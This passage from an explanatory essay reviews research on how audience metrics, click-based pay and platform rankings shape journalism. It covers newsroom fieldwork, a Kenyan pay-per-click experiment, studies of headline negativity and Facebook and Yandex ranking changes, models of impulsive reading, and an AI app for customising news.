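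The Society Pages, summarizing Christin's research, reports that the New York editors often set traffic goals, while the Paris editors sometimes described heavy reliance on traffic as a threat to journalistic integrity. Even so, some of the Paris writers said that their numbers affected their mood or their reporting decisions.

Christin explains the difference by how the two newsrooms divided up the work. At The Notebook, authority was centralised and each job had clear limits, so a writer could leave traffic to the people responsible for it. She calls this bureaucratic power. At LaPlace, roles overlapped and writers had to work out for themselves what counted as a good performance, with the click count always there to consult. She calls this disciplinary power, because people constantly assess and regulate themselves without a manager having to do it. She also gives a historical reason: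 American journalism had become more fully professionalised, which gave staff writers a standard of excellence separate from the market.

With one newsroom in each country, though, national tradition is hard to separate from other influences. LaPlace began as an independent site in 2007, but a larger media group bought it in 2011 and repeatedly asked for more traffic, so its writers faced commercial pressure even if other French media received subsidies. Differences within each newsroom seem more informative, because everyone shared the same country, owner and software. Writers in less prestigious sections and those without secure jobs relied more on metrics to prove their worth.

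*Imagined audiences as interpretive filters* (2026) also avoids comparing different countries by examining two weekly magazines at one media company that shared audience metrics. Journalists at each magazine interpreted the figures in light of who they imagined that magazine's readers to be. Journalists with the same employer and the same data can therefore interpret the data differently, although the study relies on journalists' own descriptions of what they do.

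### Making peace with the numbers

Early research found that journalists saw metrics as an intrusion from the business side, but later research found journalists much more accepting. In *Making Peace with Metrics*, Christin and Petre (2020) pooled their fieldwork to find out how journalists came to accept metrics. They describe five ways journalists reconcile metrics with their professional values.

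- Journalists separate good metrics from bad ones. They dismissed page views as "dumb" but valued retweets from prestigious colleagues.
- Editors draw attention to stories that succeed on both counts. One Times editor called a reporter into his office to show her how well her series on Afghanistan had done.
- News organisations build their own tools. The Times launched one called Stela in 2016, which showed much the same figures as commercial dashboards but in the paper's own typeface.
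- Journalists describe clicks as feedback from the public they serve.
- Editors present popular stories as a subsidy for serious ones. Jill Abramson, who ran the Times newsroom from 2011 to 2014, used to joke that lighter content was there to support the Baghdad bureau.

Only the subsidy argument includes the premise that traffic and good journalism can conflict, and it holds only if some of the money does fund reporting from Baghdad. The other four arguments can make journalists more comfortable with metrics without changing how metrics affect the news. Christin and Petre found that editors and top managers did most of this persuading.

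They use the word "overspelling" for cases in which managers make the connection between metrics and money too explicit. In December 2012, LaPlace's top editors sent the staff an email titled "the battle for the audience". A second email announced that a program would send each writer a monthly summary of their output, along with visitor figures. In a joint reply, the writers said they wanted to be part of the battle but refused quantitative targets, and asked the editors not to send out individual figures. These journalists watched their clicks closely, but they seem to have welcomed clicks as a sign of public interest and objected to them as a measure of their value to an employer. Most of them left, and by 2018 the newsroom had four full-time journalists, down from 15 four years earlier.

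Deadspin's newsroom collapsed faster. In 2019 the private equity firm Great Hill Partners bought what had been Gawker Media. The new chief executive told editors he expected page views to quadruple, and management ordered Deadspin to cover only sport. Its executive editor resigned and the company fired her replacement. Within days the entire editorial staff had quit, and traffic then plummeted.

Christin and Petre argue that the new owners failed because they did not try to reconcile traffic with the staff's values. That is probably part of the reason, but the staff also objected to the orders themselves. Both departed editors said Deadspin covered subjects other than sport partly because those stories drew good traffic, so the owners were going against what the site's own metrics showed as well as its editors' judgment. A more tactful memo might not have helped. LaPlace was also short of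 money during an industry-wide crisis and might have shrunk anyway.

### Data for the form, judgment for the content

Many journalists told Petre that some uses of metrics were acceptable and others were not. *"Traffic whoring" or simply optimizing?* (Petre, 2022) reports that staff at the Times tended to accept using metrics to guide how the paper packaged and promoted a story, but not what it covered. A reporter Petre calls Cynthia saw no harm in using data to choose between video and print, since the Times would be covering the subject either way. Tim, an editor, said that stories about East Asia generally went up at 9 p.m. in New York, in time for morning readers in Asia.

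The rule works fairly well for publication times but badly for placement, and the Times staff disagreed about whether metrics should influence placement. Cynthia said that popular opinion should not govern how prominently the paper displayed a story. Her colleague Amy considered placement an uncontroversial use of metrics, and Tim said editors might put a story on the home page if it was drawing more interest than expected. Deciding how prominently and for how long to display a story is part of gatekeeping, so metrics that guide those decisions affect which news people see, even if no story's content changes.

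Headlines cause similar trouble. The hospital story has one headline about targets and another about the patient. People who read only the headline get a different idea of the problem from each version, even though the article is the same.

Petre's counterexample is a 2013 BuzzFeed post that summarised Egypt's political upheaval in 404 words and clips from *Jurassic Park*. Under the Times's rule, this was a serious subject in a popular format. Journalists at other online outlets were outraged because they thought the format belittled people whose lives the violence had upended.

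The Times did not follow the rule everywhere either. Petre found in earlier fieldwork that traffic was a major consideration in content decisions at the paper's online departments, which chose what interactive features and blogs to create, expand or cut. In Belgium, Kenza Lamot and Steve Paulussen interviewed 21 editors for *Six Uses of Analytics* (2020) and found that they used metrics for story placement, packaging, planning, imitating successful stories, evaluating performance and forming a picture of the audience. Imitation is plainly on the content side. The last use doesn't fit on either side, because an editor will bring that picture of her readers to every discussion of what to cover.

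Editorial judgment and metrics were even harder to separate at two Chilean newsrooms. *Popularity-driven Metrics* (Dodds, de Vreese and colleagues, 2023) reports seven months of fieldwork, from August 2017 to February 2018, which Tomás Dodds divided equally between the broadcaster Canal 13 and the newspaper La Tercera. At Canal 13 he pitched stories and sat across the aisle from the website's content editor, who seldom rejected an idea but usually suggested another angle. The editor said he had known at once that an article about the singer Selena Gomez's kidney transplant would work, and at least 500 people had it open at any moment that morning. Another editor estimated that 70% of traffic came from social networks and that Facebook supplied 90% of that share, or about 63% of the total.

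La Tercera had two large Chartbeat screens on its newsroom wall. One member of its social media team wrote no articles but picked those he thought would do well on Facebook, such as one about a baby panda. He kept to the Times's rule because he only distributed finished work, but he also decided which news many people would see.

Some Canal 13 journalists resented writing about the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but used such stories to attract people to a site where they would also find more serious reporting. One said he made some decisions because of the clicks and others despite them. Dodds and colleagues present this as a way for journalists to reconcile their work with their values. The practice would also benefit readers if enough of them went on to read the serious stories, but the fieldwork doesn't establish how many did.

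Newsrooms now draw a similar line for generative AI. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) found that practitioners were willing to let AI decide how a story is presented, but considered its factual claims, interpretation and stance a core editorial responsibility. They were more divided over which stories should reach which audiences. The paper argues, however, that presentation partly shapes meaning, and that AI can adapt stories on a scale that editors may be unable to review. An editor who can compare two headlines for the hospital story couldn't read a separate version of it for every reader.

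The boundary between form and content is a poor guide to where metrics affect the news, though it may still be useful as a rule that an editor is accountable for the choice of subject.

### What a newsroom can change

A manager can decide who sees the numbers, how often, which metric they see, who may overrule it and whether pay depends on it, though she can't easily change a newspaper's history or country. The evidence on these choices is mostly suggestive, because newsrooms that made different choices also differed in other ways.

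The Belgian and German experiments give causal evidence that seeing a number can matter. But they didn't test giving or denying a whole newsroom access, and the Times's experience suggests that metrics still reach staff who are denied access. *Constructing Audience Quantification*, a study of US newsrooms by Rodrigo Zamith and colleagues, found that staff learned the norms for using metrics mostly by watching colleagues and hearing about their experiences, and looked especially to their superiors. If so, reporters who have no dashboard can still pick up their editor's enthusiasm for traffic.

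There is less evidence on how the frequency of updates matters. A Gawker writer called Chartbeat "relentless" because there was always something else he could do to raise his numbers, and one Chartbeat employee thought the product worked because its data was live. A weekly report would presumably cause less anxiety, but it would reach an editor too late to fix a dull headline on the day. None of this fieldwork compared live and weekly figures in the same newsroom.

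Changing the metric is a popular remedy. The Seattle Times, according to Digiday's *How publishers get their reporters to drive subscriptions*, gives reporters a goal of increasing the number of subscriptions they influence by 15% a year. A story has "influenced" a subscription if the reader subscribes within 30 days of reading it. The managing editor said that page views were easy to game, and that journalists already wanted to write the kind of stories that led people to subscribe. That is encouraging, but he was describing his own system. The definition is also generous, because it counts every article someone reads in the 30 days before subscribing. The Dallas Morning News also treats subscriptions as its main measure of success, but the American Press Institute reports that the paper doesn't set them as a target for journalists, because they are too far removed from a journalist's daily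 work. It uses metrics that correlate with subscriptions instead.

Subscription metrics may also change how journalists feel about success. Ben-Menachem found that when crime reporters' work did well, the move from page views to subscriptions affected whether it seemed contaminating or legitimate for the metrics to agree with their own judgment. These interviews are evidence of how the reporters felt, and don't show that crime coverage improved. Displaying a better metric may not be enough, since many people at Gawker largely ignored engaged time and watched the dial beside it.

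The power to overrule a metric is difficult to study because it can be invisible to the people it protects. Ben-Menachem found that editors handled commercial considerations themselves so that reporters could experience their work as professionally guided. A reporter may sincerely say that metrics don't influence her, even if they influenced the editor who gave her the assignment. For *Actionable and reliable*, Tenor interviewed 19 Swedish managers and held focus groups with 26 journalists who were also union representatives. The managers want data to support newsrooms but not drive them, and Tenor expects continuing tension over what that means in practice. Riemann (2025), in *Between Commodification and Autonomy*, similarly found that newsroom analytics gave managers new means of control, while professional autonomy persisted.

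An editor whose salary depends on metrics is less free to ignore them. Gawker's writers had good financial reasons to post often and to repeat what had worked, and they told Petre they did both. But Gawker also displayed its rankings publicly and attracted competitive people, so her fieldwork can't isolate the effect of pay. Researchers have had to vary pay at random to measure that effect.

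## What happens to the news when attention is rewarded?

An outlet can reward attention by tying writers' pay to clicks, and a platform can reward it by sending traffic to the stories it ranks highly. Economists had a theory of how workers respond to such rewards long before newsrooms had dashboards of audience metrics.

### Ten hours and two tasks

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A worker who is paid for the measured task loses pay for every hour she spends on another. *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper for the point that workers then give less attention to tasks that are hard to measure.

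Suppose the reporter with the hospital story has ten hours to divide. She can check the waiting-time figures, or she can raise the story's click appeal by looking for a more striking patient and a sharper headline. If she spends c hours checking and a hours on appeal, let her satisfaction be

2√c + (1 + p)√a, where c + a = 10

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task achieves less than the one before. The weights of 2 and 1 mean that she cares twice as much about accuracy as about being read, and p is the bonus her outlet pays for clicks. Her satisfaction is highest when the ratio of hours spent on appeal to hours spent checking is a/c = ((1 + p)/2)². With no bonus, she spends eight hours checking and two on appeal.

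Readers' benefit depends on both tasks. Suppose the number of readers is proportional to √a and what each reader learns is proportional to √c. The total benefit is the product of the two.

| Bonus (p) | Hours checking | Hours on appeal | Readers | Learning per reader | Total benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4 |
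| 5 | 1 | 9 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3 |

The number of readers rises in every row, so an outlet that looked only at traffic would keep raising the bonus. The first increase helps, because the reporter had been doing too little to attract readers, but the later ones do harm. These numbers are invented. If she had already been spending half her time on appeal, any bonus would have made things worse. The two tasks don't always compete. An interview with the patient who waited nineteen hours might make the story both more accurate and more appealing. Where tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward the part of the job he can measure.

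### Paying Kenyan writers by the click

Balbuzanov and colleagues tested paying writers per click at a Kenyan news site that was funded by advertising and published national and local stories by freelancers. The site had always paid 100 shillings, a little under a dollar, per article. In September 2017 it began paying 74 randomly chosen writers per click for five months and kept another 72 on the old rate. Nobody told the writers that this was an experiment.

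Under the new contract, an article with fewer than 400 views earned nothing. At 400 views it earned 50 shillings and at 800 it earned 100, the same as before. Each further thousand views added only 12 shillings. The site chose these rates so that expected earnings would stay the same, but 27% of its past articles would have earned nothing under them.

| Outcome | Pay per article | Change under pay per click |
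| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 (−74%) |
| Views per article | 1,320 | +3,925 |
| Views per writer per day | 724 | +771 (+107%) |
| Earnings per writer per day | 62 shillings | −30 (−49%) |
| Minutes spent preparing an article | 31 | +8 (+25%) |
| Share of articles on politics | 35% | +33 points |
| Share of articles on local stories | 62% | −19 points |
| Editors' quality rating (1 to 5) | 2.69 | no significant change |

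Views per article rose by 3,925 from 1,320, so they nearly quadrupled, although Balbuzanov and colleagues write that they "tripled". Part of the increase may have come from writers no longer submitting articles they expected to get few views, which raises the average without improving any article. That can't be the whole explanation, because each writer's total views also doubled, while pay fell by half. The doubling narrowly missed statistical significance in one of the alternative analyses.

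The model suggests that output fell because of risk. Balbuzanov and colleagues extend Holmström and Milgrom's approach so that writers choose how many articles to write, n, as well as how hard to work on each. At a fixed fee of α per article,

n = α / 2k₂

and at a rate of β per view,

n = (β / 2k₂) × (m + β/4k₁ − ρβσ²/2)

Here k₂ is how quickly writing more articles becomes a burden, and k₁ is the burden of extra work on a single article. The bracket starts with m, the views an article gets with minimal work, and adds the gain from working harder on it. The last term subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which grows with how widely views vary (σ²) and how much the writer dislikes risk (ρ). If she dislikes risk enough, the bracket reaches zero and she stops writing. Consistent with this, writers who had described themselves as risk-averse in an earlier survey cut their output sharply, while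 those who liked risk hardly changed theirs.

The share of articles on politics nearly doubled under the click contract, but writers published so much less that their political output fell by about half and their local output by more than four-fifths. For every 100 articles by a writer on the old contract, a writer on the click contract published about 26. About 35 of the 100 were political and 62 were local, compared with roughly 18 and 11 of the 26 (a story can be both).

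The 33-point gap is probably larger than the change the site would see if it paid all its writers by the click. Part of the gap arose because writers on the old contract wrote less about politics during the experiment. Balbuzanov and colleagues suggest that the writers paid by the click got to the popular political stories first, and editors often rejected duplicates.

The language changed too. Headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, but the number of negative words did not increase. The text of the articles became 58% more negative, measured by counting positive and negative words. A classifier also rated the articles as more toxic, though from a very low starting point. That increase did not hold up under stricter tests, but the drop in positive words in headlines did.

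Editors rated each article for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style without knowing how its writer was paid, and their ratings did not differ with the method of pay. So there is no sign that writers took time away from checking facts, as the reporter in the ten-hour example does. But a rating out of five is a coarse measure, and the articles were short, averaging about 213 words. The writers worked longer, and the extra time seems to have gone into getting views. The measurable harm was to the range of subjects and to the tone.

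The political result may depend on when the experiment took place. It began while Kenya was preparing for a second presidential vote in October 2017, after the Supreme Court had annulled the August election. The gap in traffic between the two groups was widest in the first three months. In a quieter year, the same contract might have pushed writers towards sport or celebrities. It is also hard to say that more coverage of a disputed election served readers badly. The clearer loss is in local reporting, which earlier research has linked to voter turnout and to more people standing for local office.

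Editorial checks were also minimal. Editors reviewed submissions in the order they arrived and published those that met a basic standard. Nobody assigned subjects. In a conventional newsroom, a court reporter paid by the click couldn't just stop covering the courts. So the Kenyan result is a better guide to platforms where people post what they like, such as YouTube, than to a newspaper with strong editors. Gawker, which tied pay to traffic but also had editors, falls in between.

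The site gave another 71 writers a choice between the two contracts, and 31% chose pay per click. Many of the writers who were good at attracting readers kept the flat fee, although in theory they should have chosen pay per click. The group's total views did not rise.

### What readers learn

Page views don't measure whether the people who clicked were better informed afterwards. Serra-Garcia (2026) measured this directly in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*. She hired 149 freelance writers to summarise research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate, each summary with a headline and about three sentences. All received their usual fee and could earn a $5 bonus. For one group, the bonus depended on whether a reader answered questions about the research correctly; for another, on whether a reader clicked to find out more; and for a third, on whether a reader thought people would share the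 summary widely.

When the writers were competing for attention, they left out more information but did not make more mistakes. In an earlier version, *The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (2025), Serra-Garcia reports that summaries written to inform contained an average of 4.3 accurate pieces of information from the research. Summaries written for clicks had 0.6 fewer, and those written for sharing had 0.8 fewer. The writers replaced this information with their own material, often to make the research seem relevant to the reader. Of the summaries written for clicks, 39% mentioned who or what the researchers had studied, compared with 48% of those written to inform.

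Readers who saw only a summary answered 57% of the questions correctly if the writer's aim had been to inform them, and 5.5 percentage points fewer if the writer had been after clicks. But summaries written for clicks also led more people to read the full material, 25% compared with 20%, and those people scored above 80%. What readers learn overall is a weighted average:

overall score = click rate × score after full text + (1 − click rate) × score after summary

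For the informative summaries this gives 0.20 × 82 + 0.80 × 57, or 62%. For the summaries written for clicks it gives 0.25 × 83 + 0.75 × 51.5, or about 59%. That second figure would have been about 58% if the click rate had stayed at 20%, so the extra clicks made up for well under half of the loss. The click rate would have had to reach about a third to make up for all of it.

Summaries written for sharing did worse, losing about six points overall. When people had to answer from memory, the loss was only about 2.5 points under either reward, because they had forgotten much of the detail anyway.

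The average loss was small, but most readers never clicked, and some of them were left with a false belief. People who read the summaries written for clicks were more likely to think that doctors officially recommended the behaviour described, such as eating certain vegetables to prevent cancer. In four of the five cases, there was no such recommendation. Serra-Garcia also gave the three goals to the language model GPT-3.5 and found smaller changes in the same direction.

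Her writers were freelancers with no newspaper's reputation to protect. The closest evidence on journalists comes from Germany. In *How digital media markets amplify news sentiment*, Berger (2024) planned to recruit up to 400 journalists and pay them a flat fee, an amount per click or an amount per newsletter subscription their headlines won. They would write headlines for given articles and also choose between positive, neutral and negative ones. A second experiment, planned for 1,600 people representative of the German population, would then show readers the headlines and test what they had learned.

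Capozza and colleagues report that journalists with a financial reason to attract attention produced more negative and more emotional headlines. They also found that attention-grabbing headlines attracted more attention and that people who saw them learned less. Berger had predicted that pay per subscription would also make headlines more emotional than flat pay would. This prediction matters for newsrooms that have replaced page views with subscriptions, but the summary in her *Curriculum Vitae* refers to "performance-based incentives" without separating subscriptions from page views.

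Rewarding a metric can also distort the news without raising the metric, because producers adapt to what they think will raise it. In *How an Attention Economy Affects News Headlines*, Nickl, Hills and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) found that people who earned money for clicks wrote more headlines that left out key information or didn't match the article. These headlines won no additional clicks, according to a longer account of the experiment, *The effects of an experimental attention economy*. Readers were more likely to click on headlines they rated as informative, so the writers seem to have misjudged what readers wanted. Kenyan writers' forecasts of their own page views were also often wrong by thousands, and being paid by the click did not make them more accurate.

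### Do negative headlines get more clicks?

The journalists in Berger's study became more negative when they competed for attention, but Nickl and colleagues found no such effect. Finding out whether negativity attracts more attention requires data from real sites.

The best-known evidence is from Upworthy, an American site famous for its emotional headlines, which tested different versions of them on its visitors. University of Giessen's *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* summarises an analysis of 22,743 of these trials, covering about 105,000 versions of stories. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. The effect is small in absolute terms. The trials recorded 5.7 million clicks on more than 370 million showings, a rate of about 1.5%, so one more negative word would bring roughly 35 extra clicks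 per 100,000 showings. A site that keeps choosing the winning version could still become much more negative over thousands of headlines.

Upworthy was one site with one kind of audience. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on more than 150,000 headline tests at 398 news platforms and finds no average effect of negative wording, which helped on some platforms and hurt on others. Follow-up experiments suggested that the effect depends on what readers are looking for. Those who wanted credible information tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, and it put them off even when the topic was important, but it could add to the appeal for people reading for enjoyment.

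The Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* describes a 2025 study of about 40 million headlines published by English-language outlets over two decades. Headlines became longer, more negative and more likely to be full sentences, at quality papers as well as tabloids. Right-wing outlets used negative headlines significantly more often than others. The researchers see this as "a process of cultural selection", in which wording that does well online spreads, sometimes without writers or readers noticing.

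Selection of this kind could happen even if negativity doesn't raise clicks everywhere. Editors may copy the sites where it does, or platforms may reward it in ways that a headline test on an outlet's own site would miss. But the news also changed over twenty years, and a count of headlines can't separate worse events from darker wording. Berger's comparison of print and online headlines is more informative because differences in the day's events are unlikely to explain why she found the online headlines more negative and emotional than their print counterparts.

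### Adapting to someone else's ranking

Facebook once ranked posts partly by how many likes, comments and shares they attracted, so some publishers started asking for them. A post might tell people to vote for an answer or to share the post with friends. Facebook called this engagement bait.

This is Goodhart's law again. Once publishers ask for likes, a like is a weaker sign that someone enjoyed the post, even if the ranking still predicts likes just as accurately. An ordinary trial of a new ranking could easily miss this problem, because a platform usually tries the ranking on a small share of users for a short time, and few publishers would change their work for so little traffic. The trial therefore measures how readers respond to the existing supply of stories, before publishers adapt to the new ranking.

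When publishers change their posts to attract more attention, platforms have to respond. According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* (2019), Facebook built a classifier in 2016 to detect posts that withheld information or misled readers, and penalised publishers who relied on them. In 2017 it extended the penalty to individual posts, and that December it also began to demote engagement bait.

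Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, studied what the December change did to 136 news sites. They compared visits from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which had not changed its ranking. Facebook referrals fell by 14% relative to Twitter's. The loss was concentrated in the newest quarter of the sites, where the estimates imply a drop of more than a third. Chiou and Tucker think younger sites may have relied more on bait because they had fewer loyal readers.

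Sites that were good at search engine optimisation (ranking well in search results) recovered by January, but the others did not. Chiou and Tucker suggest that the skilled sites may have found either other effective ways to attract visitors or new ways to game the ranking. If the second explanation is right, the penalty hurt the less skilled publishers most and did little to stop the gaming.

The evidence for all this is fairly weak. The 14% estimate is only marginally significant. Chiou and Tucker also checked for a change between October and November, before Facebook had done anything, and estimated a larger drop than in December, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They found that people logged off Facebook less after the change, which may mean that people liked the feed better, but that result rests on 12 monthly observations.

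A second change, in January 2018, gave priority to posts from friends and family. Publishers feared it far more than the first, yet Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect on referrals. Their data end in March, too early to show a slow decline. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) covers a longer period, uses reactions to non-news posts as a comparison, and concludes that later changes reduced the visibility of news.

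A Russian law effectively removed the reward for some outlets, so researchers could see what those outlets did without it. Yandex News was the country's largest news aggregator, a site that gathers links to other outlets' stories, and its front page showed five top items. In *Platform Power in News Aggregation*, Simonov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) combined archived front pages with 12.3 million articles and traffic data. They estimate that an outlet holding all five places for a day would gain about 380,000 visitors. For the 50 outlets in the study, that would be an increase of between 23% and 1,000%, according to the Harriman Institute's *Platform Power of News Aggregators* (2025).

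A 2016 law made aggregators liable for the content they linked to. Links to registered media outlets were exempt, according to Digital Russia Studies, a research group in Helsinki. Yandex cut independent outlets' share of its references from 20% to 10%. Readers did not seem to mind, as they clicked through from the front page at the same rate as before and Yandex kept its market share. An aggregator judging the change by those figures would have seen no problem.

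The outlets that Yandex dropped began to write longer articles and stopped tailoring their headlines to its algorithm. Simonov and colleagues conclude that the ranking had been shaping what outlets wrote as well as what people read. The change is good evidence that the earlier headlines were an adaptation to the algorithm, since outlets gave them up once they no longer helped. It is weaker evidence about quality, because a longer article isn't necessarily a better one. Independent outlets in Russia were also losing traffic under political pressure, so they may have had other reasons to write for a smaller and more committed audience.

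## How far do clicks and reading time differ from what readers value?

Rewarding attention would do readers little harm if the stories that attracted the most attention were also the ones readers valued most. An outlet that gives its best positions to its most-clicked stories is assuming that clicks indicate value. How well this serves readers depends mainly on how closely the two are correlated.

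### Choosing stories by their clicks

Suppose an editor has 1,000 possible stories and room for 100. Each story has a value to readers and a click appeal. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be the correlation between them. If r is 1, the two always move together. If r is negative, the more clickable stories tend to be worse. The editor publishes the 100 stories with the most click appeal. These average about 1.75 on click appeal, and each point of click appeal predicts r points of value, so

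average value of the published stories ≈ 1.75 × r

| Correlation (r) | Average value | Published stories with below-average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 29% |
| −0.2 | −0.35 | 64% |

Publishing 100 stories at random would give an average value of 0, and publishing the 100 most valuable would give 1.75. With a correlation of 0.3, the published stories are still a good deal more valuable on average than a random selection, though nearly three in ten are worse than the average story available. With a correlation of −0.2, choosing stories at random would give a higher average value.

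Stricter selection raises the average value of the chosen items when r is positive and lowers it when r is negative. If only the top 1% get through, the multiplier rises from 1.75 to about 2.67. The average value then rises to 2.1 when r is 0.8 and falls to −0.5 when r is −0.2. X's ranking, which shows 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates, is about that strict.

A newsroom can't calculate r from its dashboard, because the dashboard records engagement but not how much readers value a story. When producers learn to raise clicks without improving their stories, r falls, and it can probably be negative in some settings. Capozza and colleagues describe a study by Epstein and others of the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 American users. Posts from accounts the users followed reflected their stated values, but the values that the engagement-based ranking amplified correlated negatively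 with those stated values. This suggests that a ranking can move away from what people say they care about, but it doesn't measure r, because a post can clash with someone's values and still be worth reading.

### Impulsive and reflective readers

People sometimes click on things they would rather not read, which can lower the correlation between clicks and what readers value. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this to a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host sees the nearly empty bowl and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the bowl alone.

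In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, such as a post or a video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user continues without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would have been worth W to the user if spent elsewhere.

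A session therefore has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. After that the items are worth nothing to the user, who still can't leave until one of them fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two parts together gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

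Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and a platform tries increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Each increase in moreishness up to 0.75 lengthens the session and leaves the user worse off. At 0.8 the benefit of a visit would be negative, so the reflective self, which decides whether to visit, stays away, and the platform's most engaged user goes "cold turkey". A platform that kept whatever lengthened sessions would end up with sessions of eight items, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, engagement is always highest where the user's benefit is zero.

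An eight-item session can also be a very good sign. If p stays at 0 and better content holds the reflective self's interest for longer (q = 0.875), the user again reads eight items on average but gains 4.8. From session length alone, the platform cannot tell this user from the one who gained nothing.

Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable too. If v rises with moreishness, say as 1.6 + 0.8p, the user's benefit climbs from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero at a session of more than eleven items. In this case, engagement is a good guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches 0.5, but a platform that removed everything moreish would make its users worse off.

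The platform in the model has no advertisers and aims only to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. The platform infers that users who stay longer are happier, which can be wrong because people also stay on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that someone who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed for users' benefit would have the same trouble, because they too would have only users' behaviour to go on.

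Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a reason to expect automated systems to favour the impulsive self. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgments, so they are easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour will learn them best. This is a position paper and doesn't test the claim on a working recommender.

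The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which not everyone will accept. Someone who enjoys celebrity news but feels she ought not to may feel that way out of snobbery. The model also optimistically assumes that users know how long they will end up staying, so they never make a visit they should expect to regret. Real users are worse at predicting this. Capozza and colleagues cite an estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day, and that people underestimate how much they will use it.

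### What a click means to the person clicking

People click on news for many reasons besides impulse. In *What clicks actually mean* (2018), Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer watched 56 people browse the news and asked what clicking and not clicking meant to them. They found 30 distinct cognitive, affective and pragmatic considerations, and concluded that "interest" is too crude a word to cover them. *Beyond Clicks* (2014), snurb.info's notes on an early talk about the project, lists proximity, impact, recognition and curiosity among the main reasons.

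Some clicks had little to do with approval. A 26-year-old man said he tended to click on headlines he found ridiculous. Another man, 25, said he had no interest in a New Year's dive but would click if the picture showed a woman.

The absence of a click is just as ambiguous. A woman who scrolls past the hospital story may find it boring, may have learned all she wanted from the headline, or may be saving the article for the train home. The dashboard records the same thing in each case. The participants were all in the Netherlands, and the American Press Institute's *Why we click on news stories* asks whether people in other countries would give the same reasons.

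Reading time seems a better measure than clicks, because a reader who feels cheated by a headline can leave at once. Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer's *A User Perspective on Time Spent* cites Swedish research in which news about public affairs made up 9% of page views but 20% of time spent. An editor who switched from clicks to minutes would see the share for public affairs more than double, even if readers had not changed their behavior. But part of that gap may only mean that articles about public affairs are longer.

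Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer drew on three studies of how people use news, including one in which they filmed people reading and then watched the film with them. They found that time spent can understate or overstate a reader's interest. One man opened every promising article in its own tab before reading any, and the articles that caught his eye first stayed open for the shortest time. Another participant sometimes kept about fifteen tabs open for two weeks and never read some of them. Engaged time, which counts only the time when the reader is scrolling or otherwise active, excludes these forgotten tabs. But it would not have corrected for a woman who kept moving through an article while she watched a television series, because her lack of attention made her engaged time longer.

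Short visits can come from keen readers. A man who came across a long article on Facebook scanned it for signs of depth and decided within ten seconds whether to save it for later. People who read a lot of news know which parts they can skip. A Dutch survey in 2017 led newspapers to report that four in ten people barely followed the news. The survey had counted only sessions of at least five minutes. When its researchers included shorter ones, the share of people who went without news on an average day fell from 39% to 21%.

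This evidence comes from a few dozen people, so it shows how reading time can be misleading but not how often it is. Many of the errors probably cancel when an editor compares two similar articles on the same morning, since forgotten tabs and television sets will affect both. They are less likely to cancel when she compares an investigation with a list of recipes, or an experienced reader with a new one.

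### Letting readers choose how the news is written

Another approach is to give people a choice they have to think about and see whether they choose what they usually consume. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built a news app for this purpose. The app used AI to rewrite Associated Press articles on request, for example to make them less complex, more entertaining, more positive or more negative, while keeping the events and core facts the same.

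Chopra and colleagues randomly divided American volunteers into groups and gave them an incentive to use the app for ten days, after which they could use it as much or as little as they liked. One group's options included a version of each article labelled "Facts Only", with less opinion. Another group had liberal and conservative versions instead. A control group got one version of every article, picked at random and unlabelled, and didn't know that others existed.

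Readers who were offered "Facts Only" spent 46% of their time in it, more than in any other version, and 18% in the ordinary version that the app showed by default. When the political versions were offered, the ordinary version was the most used, at 37%. Democrats spent 24% of their time in the liberal version, and Republicans spent 25% in the conservative one. The Upworthy tests had found that negative words raise clicks, but when readers could explicitly choose a more negative version, they spent only 2% of their time in it.

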